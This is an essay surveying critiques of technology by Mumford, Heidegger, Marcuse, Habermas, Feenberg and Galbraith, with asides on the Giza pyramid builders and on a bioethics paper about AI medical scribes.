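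CounterPunch's *Homo Technomorphis* (2014) sums up Mumford's remedy as resistance, refusal and withdrawal, by which individuals recover their own wants. Mumford also made more constructive proposals in the 1964 essay. He wanted people to accept fewer goods in exchange for more choice about them, and to cut large systems back until human beings could intervene in them. He suggested that planners could redesign cities for walkers instead of cars, and that people could use the leisure machines gave them for work that needs skill and taste and that mass production cannot do. He took a motto, "Now let man take over!", from the astronaut John Glenn, who saved himself by taking manual control when his automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit.

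The second volume ends by promising that the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically "as soon as we choose to walk out". The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this unconvincing even as rhetoric, and complained that Mumford did not explain how the change would happen. The reviewer argued that if the most conscientious scientists all resigned, less scrupulous ones would replace them, and that control over research was a political matter, like a government's decision to support farm prices.

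This criticism seems right. A labourer at Giza who privately stopped believing in the pharaoh still had to obey an overseer, and would have gained little unless thousands of others stopped believing at the same time. Heisenberg's industrialising states faced the same coordination problem with one another. Mumford's own history shows that megamachines can collapse, but he attributes this to defeat, revolt and the death of a ruler as well as to lost faith. His theory therefore gives good reason to think that the course is not fixed, but it doesn't explain how people could act together to change it.

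### What archaeologists found at Giza

Archaeologists have learned much about the pyramid builders since Mumford wrote. AERA's *The Lost City of the Pyramids* reports that a team led by the Egyptologist Mark Lehner began digging 400 metres south of the Sphinx in 1988 and uncovered a settlement from the time of the pyramids. Harvard Magazine's *Who Built the Pyramids?* (2003) contrasts Lehner's findings with the Hollywood image of captives driven by whips, and raises the possibility that all levels of Egyptian society took part. Discover's *Who Built the Egyptian Pyramids?* reports barracks that could have slept 1,600 or more, and the remains of plentiful bread, beef, mutton and fish.

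The finding that the builders were not slaves weakens Mumford's argument less than it might seem to. He did refer to slavery in his 1964 essay, but his account of the pyramids describes farmers who were drafted temporarily. AERA, the research group that excavates the settlement, still thinks teams of forty may have lived in its long galleries while they served a term of compulsory labour for the crown. Papyri from a Red Sea port include the diary of a man named Merer, who recorded his team's work bringing materials to Giza. Standard teams, conscription and written records are largely what we would expect from Mumford's theory.

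Mumford's numbers and his account of the workers' psychology are less well supported. The figure of 100,000 men comes from Herodotus, who wrote about two thousand years after the pyramids were built. According to Colombia One's *Skilled Workers, Not Slaves, Built Egypt’s Pyramids, Study Claims*, the Egyptologist Zahi Hawass estimates that the food supply could have supported around 10,000 people a day. Even if a new group of 10,000 had arrived every quarter, only 40,000 would have served in a year. Mumford also claimed that the workers gave up all initiative, yet they painted names such as "the Drunkards of Menkaure" on blocks inside the monuments, where nobody was meant to see them. Mumford knew of similar names and thought such men would have felt at home on an assembly line, but the names look more like signs of team spirit. The workers' good meals also suggest that the crown was already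 using rewards, which Mumford treated as largely a modern substitute for force.

The other historical difficulty is the gap of several thousand years between the pyramids and the modern state. The historian Carroll Quigley admired many of Mumford's insights, but in *Two Conflicting Views of the Same Society* (1970) he found Mumford's history too episodic to win general assent and compared it to "a lawyer's brief indicting the present". Mumford sometimes writes as if one machine had lain dormant since the pharaohs, and he offers little evidence that anyone handed it down. His better argument is that the form returns wherever an army, a bureaucracy and a priesthood work together under one command. Historians can test that claim case by case, without having to show unbroken descent. Even without a continuous history, Mumford makes a good point that a large organisation can treat people as interchangeable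 parts whatever equipment it has. New machines are not needed for this and do not explain it on their own.

### AI scribes in medicine

*Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025) applies the theory to AI scribes, systems that record a medical consultation and write the notes. Brosnahan, a bioethics researcher at the University of Otago, combines Mumford's ideas with those of the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. McGilchrist holds that the brain's left hemisphere attends to the world narrowly, to classify and control things, while the right takes in context and relationships. Brosnahan argues that technology embodies the left hemisphere's kind of attention. A scribe records the words of a consultation but misses much of what tone, gesture and silence convey. He expects that hospitals already run for efficiency will fill any time the scribe saves with more patients and more paperwork, and that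 doctors will gradually become operators of a system.

The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new data. Its most direct evidence comes from another team's report on a year of scribe use, and most of that evidence is favourable. In that report, 84 per cent of doctors and 56 per cent of patients described good experiences. Almost 40 per cent of patients said the doctor spent more time than usual talking to them, and nearly half said the doctor looked at the screen less. The scribes saved more than 15,700 hours over 2.5 million uses, or about 23 seconds per use.

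Brosnahan accepts that these results show some democratic potential, but objects that hours saved and notes generated are measures favoured within the megamachine. This objection doesn't apply to the patients' answers about conversation, which is what he fears losing. He also cites a 1997 study in which doctors who had never been sued by patients spent 18.3 minutes on a visit, compared with 15.0 minutes for those who had. The study supports the value of time and attention, but it predates AI scribes and would count in their favour if they free doctors to talk. The research he cites on automation and declining skills gives a better reason for concern, though it doesn't measure what happens to doctors who use scribes.

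The prediction about saved time does not depend on the controversial theory of the hemispheres. Researchers could test the prediction by tracking appointment lengths and patient numbers for several years after a hospital adopts scribes. Brosnahan's more general claim, that technology has an innate tendency towards the totalitarian, is harder to test. It also differs from the view of Mumford, who thought that a potter's wheel or a loom could belong to a democratic technics from the start. Brosnahan's position is closer to Ellul's, although he still hopes that doctors and hospitals can make the conditions of use democratic.

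## Heidegger on enframing

Like Mumford, Martin Heidegger traced technology's power to how people understand the world, but he did not think they could change that understanding just by deciding to. His main statement is *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), which he developed from one of four lectures that, according to *Constellating Technology*, he gave to the Club of Bremen on a single day in December 1949. The essay is difficult, largely because Heidegger gives ordinary German words new meanings, but readers can follow the main steps without most of the vocabulary.

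### Technology as a way of revealing

Heidegger begins with the instrumental view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. He calls this view "uncannily correct", since it fits a radar station as well as a weather vane. But he thinks a correct description can still miss what matters most about a thing, so he asks what a means is. A means brings something about, which makes it a kind of cause, so he turns to the four causes that philosophers have drawn from Aristotle.

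Heidegger's example is a silver chalice for a religious rite. He argues that the Greeks held the silver, the shape of a chalice, the rite and the silversmith jointly responsible for it, whereas a modern reader would probably call only the silversmith a cause, because he makes it. For the Greeks, the smith's part was to consider the other three together and so let the chalice appear. Heidegger calls this *bringing-forth*, a term that also covers the opening of a blossom, which happens without a craftsman. In both cases something hidden comes into view, which he calls *revealing*. He concludes that technology is a way of revealing before it is a way of making.

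Heidegger's essay is about how things appear to people before they decide what to do with them. For example, a silversmith who picks up a lump of silver sees a possible chalice, while a metal dealer sees a number of ounces at the current price. They will do different things with the lump because each already sees it as a different sort of thing.

### Bringing forth and challenging forth

Modern technology also reveals things, but through what Heidegger calls *challenging*, in which people demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. The sails of an old windmill turn only while the wind blows. A coal district, by contrast, appears as a deposit of fuel, and companies stockpile the coal so that its heat is available to run a factory. A peasant sowed grain and watched over its growth, but agriculture "is now the mechanized food industry".

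Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The water turns turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables carries the current to wherever someone wants it. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. Heidegger writes that engineers have now in effect built the river into the power station, making the Rhine a supplier of water power. He considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and replies that it is one only as a sight to which the holiday industry sends tour groups. He contrasts this Rhine with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn.

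The contrast between old and new technology is less sharp than Heidegger makes it. Millers dammed streams and stored water in ponds long before anyone generated electricity. He could answer that a millpond served one mill, while a power station feeds a network in which people convert, store, distribute and redirect energy without ever reaching a final use. But this is a difference of degree, and his argument requires modern technology to be different in kind.

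### Standing-reserve and enframing

*Standing-reserve* (*Bestand*, ordinarily "stock") is Heidegger's term for whatever stands ready for further use and matters only for that readiness. To an airline, a plane on the runway is transport capacity, even though it seems to be simply an object. Every part of it must be fit for take-off. Heidegger calls such a machine "completely unautonomous" because it has its place only within a system of ordering, so he is not claiming that machines now act independently.

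The same thing happens to people. Heidegger points to the phrase "human resources" and to talk of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather and measures felled timber the same way, but now supplies a timber industry that provides cellulose for paper. Publishers use the paper for newspapers and magazines, and readers take their opinions from these. The forester serves this chain whether he knows it or not. Still, Heidegger says people never become mere standing-reserve, because they also do the ordering.

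*Enframing* (*Gestell*) is Heidegger's name for this whole way of revealing. In everyday German a *Gestell* is a bookrack or a skeleton, and he admits that his use of the word is strange. He wants the prefix *Ge-*, as in the German word for a mountain range, to suggest a gathering of many acts of ordering. Enframing is not a machine or the sum of all machines. Nor is it an opinion that someone invented and others adopted, because Heidegger holds that nobody controls how things show themselves in a given age.

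Heidegger argues that enframing was at work before there were engines, because physics already approached nature as a set of forces that people can calculate in advance. He therefore rejects the view that technology is applied science, which the dates seem to support, since mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery in the late eighteenth. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, quotes a lecture course in which Heidegger called the present "an age of the machine because it is the technological age". Because he treats artefacts as a result of enframing rather than its cause, Heidegger is not a technological determinist in Bimber's strict sense.

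### Why control cannot remove the danger

For Heidegger, the danger of enframing lies in how people come to see themselves and the world, rather than in machines that might kill them, though he knew that machines could. People who see everything as stock may come to see themselves as stock too, while imagining that they are lords of the earth. Enframing also "drives out every other possibility of revealing", so people no longer notice that it is only one way for things to appear. Thomson calls the worst outcome a "double forgetting", in which people lose the capacity to find meaning in things and forget that they have lost anything. They might be quite content, since they would have endless ways to improve themselves.

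For Heidegger, trying to control technology is itself a form of enframing, because it treats technology as one more thing to put in order for a purpose. Similarly, a government that limits logging to secure the next century's timber supply may save the forest, but it still treats the trees as stock. Heidegger writes in *The Turning* (1962) that the danger of enframing stays hidden because technology keeps looking like a means in human hands. In a 1955 address, he said that no commission of statesmen or scientists could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age".

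The argument does not show that control is useless. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer whether or not the governments that signed it regard the atmosphere as a resource. Thomson accepts this. He credits generations of activists with real progress on nuclear arms, and says that Heidegger does not excuse anyone from fixing the problems they can fix. He objects to the pressure to act at once, which he also sees in responses to AI such as the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in development. He thinks this pressure keeps people from asking why such problems recur.

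Heidegger's claim is only that control may remove a hazard and leave the underlying way of seeing in place. He calls this way of seeing the "supreme danger" and considers it worse than lethal machines. That ranking depends on a view about what makes a human life worth living, and the essay offers little to persuade a reader who thinks survival comes first.

### Releasement and art

Heidegger does not regard enframing as permanent. He describes it as something sent to human beings in the course of history, but insists that it is "never a fate that compels". He quotes Hölderlin's lines that where danger is, the saving power also grows. His reasoning seems to be that anyone who recognises enframing as a way of revealing has already seen that other ways are possible, and that people have a part in them.

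The practical side of this is *releasement* (*Gelassenheit*), a calm readiness to use technical devices without depending on them. In the 1955 address, translated in *Discourse on Thinking*, Heidegger says that it would be foolish to attack technology blindly, since everyone needs it, but that people find themselves shackled to their devices before they notice. He thinks they should be able to let go of them at any time. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, gives the example of Amish people who leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls will not interrupt life with their families and neighbours. He admits that the rule is hard to apply to pacemakers and hearing aids. The Amish example may also support more than he intends, because these communities decide together which devices to admit, which looks much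 like the deliberate direction of technology that Heidegger thought could not address the underlying problem.

The essay ends with art. The Greek word *techne*, from which "technology" comes, once covered the fine arts as well as the crafts, so art is close enough to technology to confront it, but also different enough to offer an alternative. Thomson illustrates the difference with Michelangelo, who drew the figure of David out of one particular block of marble rather than treating it as mere raw material. Heidegger writes that no one can tell whether art can play this role for a whole society.

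### How the claim differs from Ellul's

Readers often group Heidegger with Ellul, but Roden's *In and Out of Control* calls Ellul's account naturalistic and Heidegger's transcendental, which means that Heidegger asks what must already be in place for things to appear to people as they do. In the forester's case, Ellul would ask what happens to a man who fells trees more slowly than his competitors, while Heidegger asks how the forest came to look like a quantity of cellulose before anyone compared methods of felling it.

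Both accounts could be true, but different evidence bears on them. If owners can suppress an efficient machine for decades, that counts against Ellul's automatism. It doesn't count against Heidegger's account, since the owners may still see both the machine and the patent as resources. Heidegger also doesn't offer a mechanism that historians could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains that he sees technology as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that has been growing for almost twenty-five centuries. Historical evidence could show, at most, whether people in different periods described rivers, forests and one another in the ways he says.

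### The charge of essentialism

Many later philosophers of technology have rejected the idea that all modern technologies share one essence. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg agrees with Heidegger that technology is not neutral and that people overlook much of what they sacrifice to it. But he objects that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs", or between farming techniques and the Holocaust. Feenberg also presents a dilemma. If enframing is only an attitude, people could free themselves without changing any devices, but a generation of environmental politics suggests that this is not enough. If enframing is built into the devices, Heidegger should be able to say how to design better ones, and he never does.

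The American philosopher Don Ihde presses the objection in *Heidegger's Technologies* with the example of musical instruments, which do not fit the pattern of standing-reserve. A defender of Heidegger could reply that an orchestra's manager may treat even violins and violinists as resources. But the violinist relates to the violin differently, so enframing is at most the dominant way of seeing, not yet the only one. Ihde also denies that there was ever an earlier, authentic age to return to. According to Lagdameo (2023), he thinks Heidegger's praise of rural life is impractical and ignores the politics of technologies.

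The background to Feenberg's mention of the Holocaust is the 1949 lecture on which the essay is based, where Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. The published text keeps the remark about agriculture but drops the comparison. Heidegger had made speeches for Hitler in 1933 and 1934. After the war his former student Marcuse, whose critique of technology has much in common with his, urged him to renounce Nazism publicly, and Heidegger refused.

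Thomson argues that Heidegger broke philosophically with Nazism through his critique of technology. On this reading, he first saw in Nazi eugenics how the drive to master objects could extend to people, making them material for breeding. This gives the essay a more serious origin than nostalgia for rural life. But it also treats genocide as a symptom of the age, which draws attention away from the people who ordered it and from those who, like Heidegger, had supported the Nazi government. Melman's complaint about talk of runaway weapons applies even more strongly here.

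Thomson replies to the charge of essentialism by arguing that critics have misread the word "essence". Heidegger uses it almost as a verb, for the way things come to appear during one period of history, which can change. He says outright that he does not mean a common feature, in the way that all oaks and birches are trees. Thomson adds that Heidegger did not condemn every modern construction, since he could discuss a motorway interchange as something that puts people in touch with the meanings of their world.

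This answers the accusation that Heidegger believed in a timeless essence. It does not answer Feenberg's main point, because Heidegger would still diagnose a power cable and a bomb in the same way even if the way of revealing is temporary. Thomson also concedes part of the political objection. He thinks Feenberg is probably right that Heidegger leaves no room for democratic control of technology, and blames Heidegger's "excessively dim view of democracy".

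### The empirical turn

Since about the 1980s, most philosophers in the field have moved from studying what van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, calls "Technology, with a big T" to studying individual technologies. This shift is known as the empirical turn. Ihde studies how devices come between people and the world and change what people perceive, and Peter-Paul Verbeek has extended the approach to moral questions. An ultrasound scan, for example, can lead parents to see a foetus as a possible patient and so confront them with a decision. This approach keeps Heidegger's insight that technology affects how things appear, but allows the effect to differ from one device to the next.

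Feenberg thinks the turn has drawbacks too. Detailed case studies show that people adopt technologies differently in different places, but seldom address whether modern societies are nonetheless becoming alike. If Japanese and Americans end up disagreeing only about sushi and hamburgers, he writes, cultural difference will no longer matter. He therefore looks for differences in the structure of technology itself, which would let him keep Heidegger's question about the modern world as a whole without accepting Heidegger's single answer.

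## Marcuse on technological rationality

Feenberg's search for differences in the structure of technology goes back to his teacher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979). Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist scholars who went into exile when Hitler came to power. They wanted to understand why workers in rich countries had not overthrown capitalism. Marcuse came to believe that people in these countries reasoned in a way that left them no grounds for opposing their society. He called this way of reasoning *technological rationality*, and said it accepts only what is efficient within the existing system.

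### Reason as the choice of means

The idea owes much to Max Weber, who described modern history as the spread of calculation and efficient administration. Reason in this sense helps people choose means but not ends. Marcuse's colleagues Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno drew a darker conclusion in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written during the Second World War. As Feenberg (1996) explains in *Marcuse or Habermas*, they held that to control an object is already to dominate it, and that in the struggle to survive, people had mastered nature and suppressed much of their own nature.

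Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, contrasts two kinds of reason. Middle-class thinkers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries held that each person should use reason to examine society's standards and reject the false ones. This ideal suited a society in which many people worked for themselves. Competition then favoured the firms with the most machinery, small producers lost their independence, and most people ended up doing tasks that others had set. Being reasonable came to mean doing those tasks efficiently.

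Marcuse gives the example of a motorist on a long journey who takes his route from the highway map. Signs tell him what to admire, advertisers tell him where to stop for a drink, and the builders have put the car park where the view is best. Marcuse grants that all this is for the motorist's benefit and that he gets what he wants, but anyone who insisted on going his own way would look like a crank. Factory workers were in a similar position under the scientific management of the American engineer F. W. Taylor, who promised to replace the employer's arbitrary power with natural laws that bound both sides. A measurement is harder for workers to dispute than a foreman's opinion, even when the managers have decided what to measure.

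Marcuse thought that much of the labour movement had come to reason in the same way. To bargain with large firms, workers needed large organisations, whose officials came to care more about the organisation's success than about the new society it had promised. Still, in 1941 he regarded machinery itself as neutral. Nazi Germany had used efficient industry for terror, but he thought the same industry could abolish scarcity and shorten working hours. He even hoped that a civil service under democratic control could protect the public from private interests.

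### Comfort and produced needs

By the 1960s Marcuse was much less hopeful. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argues that rich societies overcome opposition with "Technology rather than Terror". In a *one-dimensional society*, people no longer compare what exists with what could exist, so they have no standard by which to condemn it. He saw this tendency under both capitalism and communism. He thought people had stopped asking for a different way of life because the one they had was good, "much better than before".

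Marcuse describes how this feels to the owner of a new car. The owner enjoys its power and shine, then realises that it will soon need repairs, that it is too big to park, and that the manufacturer could have made a better one for less. He feels cheated, but he tells himself that other people have to make a living too and that everyone is better off than they used to be, and his irritation fades into "one rather pleasant feeling".

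Mumford's bribe consists of goods that people may have good reason to want, but Marcuse thinks the system also produces much of the wanting. Galbraith traced part of it to the way large firms manage demand. Marcuse calls a need *false* if particular social interests have imposed it on people and it perpetuates toil, aggression, misery or injustice, even if people enjoy satisfying it. His examples include most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. Marcuse takes the fact that a worker and his boss watch the same television programme as a sign that they share the needs that keep the boss in place, not that classes have disappeared.

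It is hard to say who could identify a false need. Marcuse holds that individuals must decide for themselves and that no tribunal may decide for them. But he thinks they can do so only once they are free, because until then their answers are not really their own. Taken strictly, this means nobody in a one-dimensional society could say which needs are false, although Marcuse names some himself. He expects that if all advertising and mass entertainment stopped, people would fall into a "traumatic void" in which they might begin to think. A more modest test is whether people still want something after they learn how they came to want it. Some wants would fail this test, though probably not the wish for a washing machine.

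### How criticism loses its force

Marcuse argues that when comfort fails to silence people, society turns their protest into one more style of life. Zen, existentialism and the manners of the beatniks contradict the business world but do it no harm. He says the same thing happens to art. Baudelaire's poems once offered readers a view from outside ordinary life, but now drugstores sell them. Marcuse agrees with critics who reply that more people can now read the classics, but he says the books have lost the distance from daily life that made them disturbing.

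Language is the other obstacle to criticism. The physicist P. W. Bridgman had proposed that a concept such as length means only the operations by which we measure it. Marcuse thinks this way of defining concepts does damage when people apply it to society, and his best evidence is a study of labour relations at the Hawthorne works of the Western Electric Company. Workers there complained that the washrooms were unsanitary and that piece rates were too low. The researchers considered these complaints vague and translated them into particulars. The washroom complaint became a report that somebody had once found dirt in a washbowl, and the company put an attendant in the washrooms. One man who complained about rates had a wife in hospital, so the researchers decided that his real trouble was the doctor's bills. The attendant was an improvement, but the researchers had reduced low wages, a complaint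 all the workers could have made together, to one man's personal problem.

Marcuse brings much the same charge against J. L. Austin and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tried to clear up philosophical puzzles by studying how people ordinarily use words. He ridicules Austin's careful account of being unsure whether something tastes of pineapple, and he treats Wittgenstein's remark that philosophy "leaves everything as it is" as a surrender. Winner complained about this treatment of ordinary-language philosophy, and it does seem unfair. Philosophers can describe how people use a word without approving of what they do with it. Marcuse himself relies on ordinary usage when he objects to the phrase "clean bomb", which sounds monstrous only to someone who knows what "clean" normally means. He also admires slang such as "boob tube" as popular defiance of official speech, which is hard to reconcile with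 his claim that ordinary language has lost the means of criticism.

### The protests that followed

Within a few years of the book's publication, students were in revolt in several rich countries. In the *Foreword* to a collection of essays on Marcuse, Calhoun calls him a key influence on the New Left. Mawatari (2015), in *Herbert Marcuse's Conception of a Theory of Technology*, published in Japanese, counts him among the thinkers whose theories supported the student movements in the United States, Germany, France and Japan. Many of these students had grown up in comfortable homes with television, so comfort had not removed the motive for opposition as thoroughly as Marcuse feared.

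Marcuse warned that *One-Dimensional Man* would waver between two hypotheses: that advanced industrial society can contain any fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces exist which may break through. He thought the first tendency was dominant. In the last pages he placed a faint hope in outcasts, persecuted minorities and the unemployed, who opposed the system from outside, and he wrote with respect of unarmed marchers who faced dogs, stones and bombs for the most basic civil rights. But the civil-rights marchers also held the United States to principles it already professed, so they were not simply outsiders, and they won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Their appeal to those principles is closer to the critical reason of Marcuse's 1941 essay, which condemns a society by its own ideals.

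A defender of Marcuse could answer that these laws were concessions that left the economic system intact, and he did expect concessions. But if every successful reform counts as absorption, only a revolution could count against the thesis. It is more useful to compare what different movements asked for with what they got, and on that comparison the thesis fits protest as a way of life much better than it fits movements with specific demands. Shops were soon selling the music and clothes of the counterculture, much as Marcuse would have predicted. Even his own work has been partly absorbed, since Calhoun observes that readers often approach it with nostalgia for the sixties or reduce it to a place in the curriculum. But the civil-rights movement changed who could vote, and the environmentalists' Clean Air Act changed how engineers design cars.

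### Domination as technology

In the most ambitious part of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse claims that domination belongs to modern technical reason itself, not only to how people use technology. Aristotle had explained natural things partly by their purposes, whereas Galileo and his successors described nature by what they could measure. Nature described this way has no ends of its own, so people can treat it as material for almost any end. Marcuse accepts that such a science is neutral, but thinks its neutrality makes it so useful to those in power, who supply the ends. In the same period, employers came to treat workers as units of labour measured in time. Marcuse concludes that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but as technology".

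This resembles Heidegger's account of nature as standing-reserve, though scholars disagree about how much Marcuse owed to his former teacher. Abromeit argues that Marcuse drew more on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and always held that social and historical conditions ultimately determine technology. Marcuse gives people a larger role than Heidegger does, because he thinks that dominant interests chose this course from among several and that a different society could choose another.

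Marcuse's argument is weakest in its step from measuring nature to dominating people. Marcuse himself asks whether the connection is causal or only "sociological hindsight". He replies that science grew up within a practical world already directed toward control. That may be so, but a method can serve purposes other than those that first encouraged it. Doctors, for example, treat the body as a measurable object, usually for the patient's good.

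Marcuse hoped for a different science as well as a different technology. He writes that scientists in a peaceful society would arrive at new concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts", but he doesn't say what such a fact would be. He denies wanting to revive pre-modern physics and accepts that the scientific method is at present the only valid one. His proposals for technology are clearer. He wants machines to take over all necessary drudgery. Planners could calculate the least labour that would meet everyone's vital needs, and engineers could build that aim into the machinery from the start. In the conclusion he says that technological rationality, "stripped of its exploitative features", should be the only guide to planning basic goods. If people can remove the exploitation and keep the rationality, then domination was not inherent in it after all.

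Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, traces such difficulties to two strands in Marcuse's thought. In the first, which comes from Marx, capitalism has shaped technology to serve its own purposes, and a better society could reshape it. In the second, which is close to Heidegger or Ellul, technical reason dominates under any social system. The first strand allows for reform, and most of Marcuse's good examples support it.

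### Habermas's reply

In 1968 Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, answered Marcuse in the essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. By Feenberg's account, Habermas began from the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen's idea that people invent one device after another to supplement the body and mind. If that is right, technology is a project of the whole human species, not of one class or period. Every society has to control things to survive, and even engineers who designed machines to respect ecological limits would still be trying to control nature. Habermas thought that Marcuse wanted people to treat nature as a partner in conversation, and that this confused controlling things with reaching an understanding through talk, which is possible only between people.

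Habermas locates the fault in the spread of technical thinking to matters that people should settle by discussion. Engineers can work out how to make a road safer, but the town's residents should decide whether to have the road at all. If officials treat both questions as technical problems, the residents lose their say even though nobody has openly taken it away. Habermas later called this process the colonisation of the lifeworld, meaning that markets and administration take over areas of life that depend on shared understanding.

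Marcuse's defenders think Habermas misread him. Feenberg points out that the phrase "fraternal relation to nature" is Habermas's, and that Marcuse only asked people to recognise that natural things have potentialities of their own. Agger argues that Marcuse's hope for a new science is truer to Marx, and that rejecting it leads to mere political reformism. But being truer to Marx does not make the hope reasonable, and Habermas was right that any usable technology involves some control.

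Habermas's weakness is that he says little about technology inside its proper sphere. Feenberg notes that *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas's main work of the 1980s, has no index entry for "technology". But factory managers can introduce equipment that raises the return on capital and makes the work more painful, and then defend it as efficient. Confining technology to settings like the factory would not help the people who work there.

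### Values in the design

Feenberg agrees with Habermas that technology can intrude where it does not belong. For example, in the 1930s and 1940s doctors promoted infant formula in the mistaken belief that it was healthier than breast milk. Formula made feeding more complicated, and in countries without clean water it spread diarrhoea, which required more medical treatment. But Feenberg also agrees with Marcuse that social values enter technology even where it does belong. The definition of efficiency as the ratio of output to input holds in any society, but to apply it, somebody has to decide what counts as an input, an output or a waste product, and whether a worker's sore back is a cost.

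A design can have this kind of bias even if its designer is not prejudiced. Feenberg compares it to an examination that applies the same rules to every candidate but uses questions familiar to only one cultural group, so that another group does worse. People can correct a design as they can correct the examination, by changing the assumptions built into it. This doesn't require the new science that Marcuse hoped for, since engineers can apply existing principles differently, as environmentalists have pressed them to do.

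Feenberg's best-known example is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone administration distributed free to millions of households in the 1980s. Its planners meant it mainly for looking up information such as telephone numbers and train times. But hackers found a way to let users message each other, and anonymous conversation, much of it flirtatious, soon became one of the network's most popular uses. Companies then built services around it.

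The case supports Feenberg against the more pessimistic side of Marcuse, because ordinary users changed the purpose of a large state project without first escaping the society that built it. But the change was fairly easy, because the network could already carry messages in both directions and the telephone administration earned money from the time people spent talking. Workers who want a slower assembly line have neither advantage, since they cannot alter the line by using it and the owner may lose money if they succeed.

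## Galbraith on the technostructure and the planning corporation

Galbraith was a Harvard economist who had run American price controls early in the Second World War. In his bestseller *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that advanced technology forces firms to plan, that planning forces them to control their markets, and that power therefore passes from owners and customers to the specialists who do the planning. His claims are easier to test than Ellul's or Heidegger's because many of them concern profits, prices and sales.

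### From the first Ford to the Mustang

Galbraith defines technology as the systematic application of scientific or other organised knowledge to practical tasks. No single science covers how to make a whole car, so a firm has to divide the work until each piece falls within some specialist's knowledge. A metallurgist can work on the engine block and a chemist on the paint, but somebody has to fit the results together.

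Henry Ford and his partners formed the Ford Motor Company in June 1903 and had a car on the market by October. They issued $100,000 of stock, only $28,000 of it for cash, and employed an average of 125 men. They could get ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. The Dodge brothers, whose machine shop made the engine and chassis, could have switched to steam power within hours. The company quickly fixed faults when customers complained that the brakes did not work and a Los Angeles dealer reported that the front wheels turned the wrong way.

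Ford launched the Mustang in the spring of 1964, after three and a half years of preparation. By then the company had 317,000 employees and assets of about $6 billion. It spent $9 million on engineering and styling and $50 million on tooling. The designers settled the car's form in late 1962, and for the next eighteen months Ford could not easily change it, because the tools and even the steel were specific to that car. Correcting faulty steering would have taken far longer and cost far more than in 1903.

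The Mustang needed more time, capital and specialists than the first Ford, and a large organisation to coordinate them. All this made a wrong guess about costs or customers very expensive, so the company had to plan. Galbraith found the same pattern in warfare. Philip II of Spain decided in 1587 to invade England although he had no navy, and a little over a year later he sent 130 ships, many of them merchant vessels. Galbraith thought a leading industrial power would need at least twenty years to build a modern fleet of that size.

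The car example mixes the effects of technology with those of scale. Tools that fit only one model pay for themselves if a firm sells many copies. A firm that builds a few sports cars a week could use much of the same engineering with simpler, more adaptable equipment. Part of Ford's inflexibility therefore came from a commercial decision to sell cars cheaply in large numbers.

### Replacing the market

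Galbraith's idea of planning includes control as well as forecasting. A firm cannot schedule production years ahead if the price of its materials or the number of its customers may change without warning, so it tries to control both. An oil company can buy its own wells (vertical integration), which replaces its exposure to the price of crude oil with smaller uncertainties such as the cost of drilling. A very large firm can also put pressure on the companies it deals with. General Motors made about half of all American cars, and few of its suppliers could afford to lose its business, especially as it could threaten to make their parts itself. Its rivals avoided price wars because they expected General Motors to survive one. Large firms can also sign long-term contracts with each other that fix prices and quantities.

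Size also helps a firm survive its mistakes. General Dynamics lost $425 million on jet airliners around 1960 but narrowly stayed in business because it also sold missiles, submarines and telephones. For the most demanding projects, such as weapons and spacecraft, the state paid for the research and guaranteed to buy the result. Galbraith remarked that this fully planned economy was "warmly regarded by those who know it best", including businessmen who praised free enterprise.

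Galbraith concluded that "the enemy of the market is not ideology but the engineer". He thought Soviet planners and American corporations were responding to the same technical needs, and that the two systems were converging. In his view, people who disliked planning would have to give up jet aircraft and nuclear power stations, since no firm without control over its market could build them.

The review *Galbraith on the New Capitalism* describes much of this argument as technological determinism and finds it at odds with Galbraith's wish to reform the system. The argument is deterministic mainly in MacKenzie and Wajcman's second sense, as a theory of society. Galbraith writes that technology has "an initiative of its own" but also responds to other changes, and in his examples companies and governments choose which technologies to pay for.

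### Why power passes to the technostructure

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American corporations had lost control to managers. Chirat (2021), in *When Berle and Galbraith brought political economy back to life*, concludes that Berle influenced Galbraith at least as much as John Maynard Keynes did. But Galbraith thought much of the managers' power had in turn passed to people below them.

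Galbraith starts from the rule that power goes to whoever supplies what is hardest to obtain or replace. When good land was scarce, landowners held power. In the nineteenth century industry needed capital, and power passed to those who had it. By the 1960s large firms were financing themselves from profits and seldom depended on bankers. In a later edition of the book, he reports that American businesses saved $198 billion in 1976, compared with $78 billion for individuals. But firms could not easily obtain a group of specialists who worked well together.

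Galbraith named this body the *technostructure*. It includes everyone who contributes specialised knowledge to a company's decisions, from senior executives down to those just above the clerical and manual workforce. His example is an imaginary toaster that prints a message on the toast. Engineers would have to say whether General Electric could make it and at what cost, and market researchers whether anyone would buy it. The company's president could approve their findings but could not sensibly overrule them without asking another group of specialists. Galbraith had been in the same position as head of price control. Proposals reached him after lawyers, accountants and economists had worked on them, and he would have needed hours or days to reopen one.

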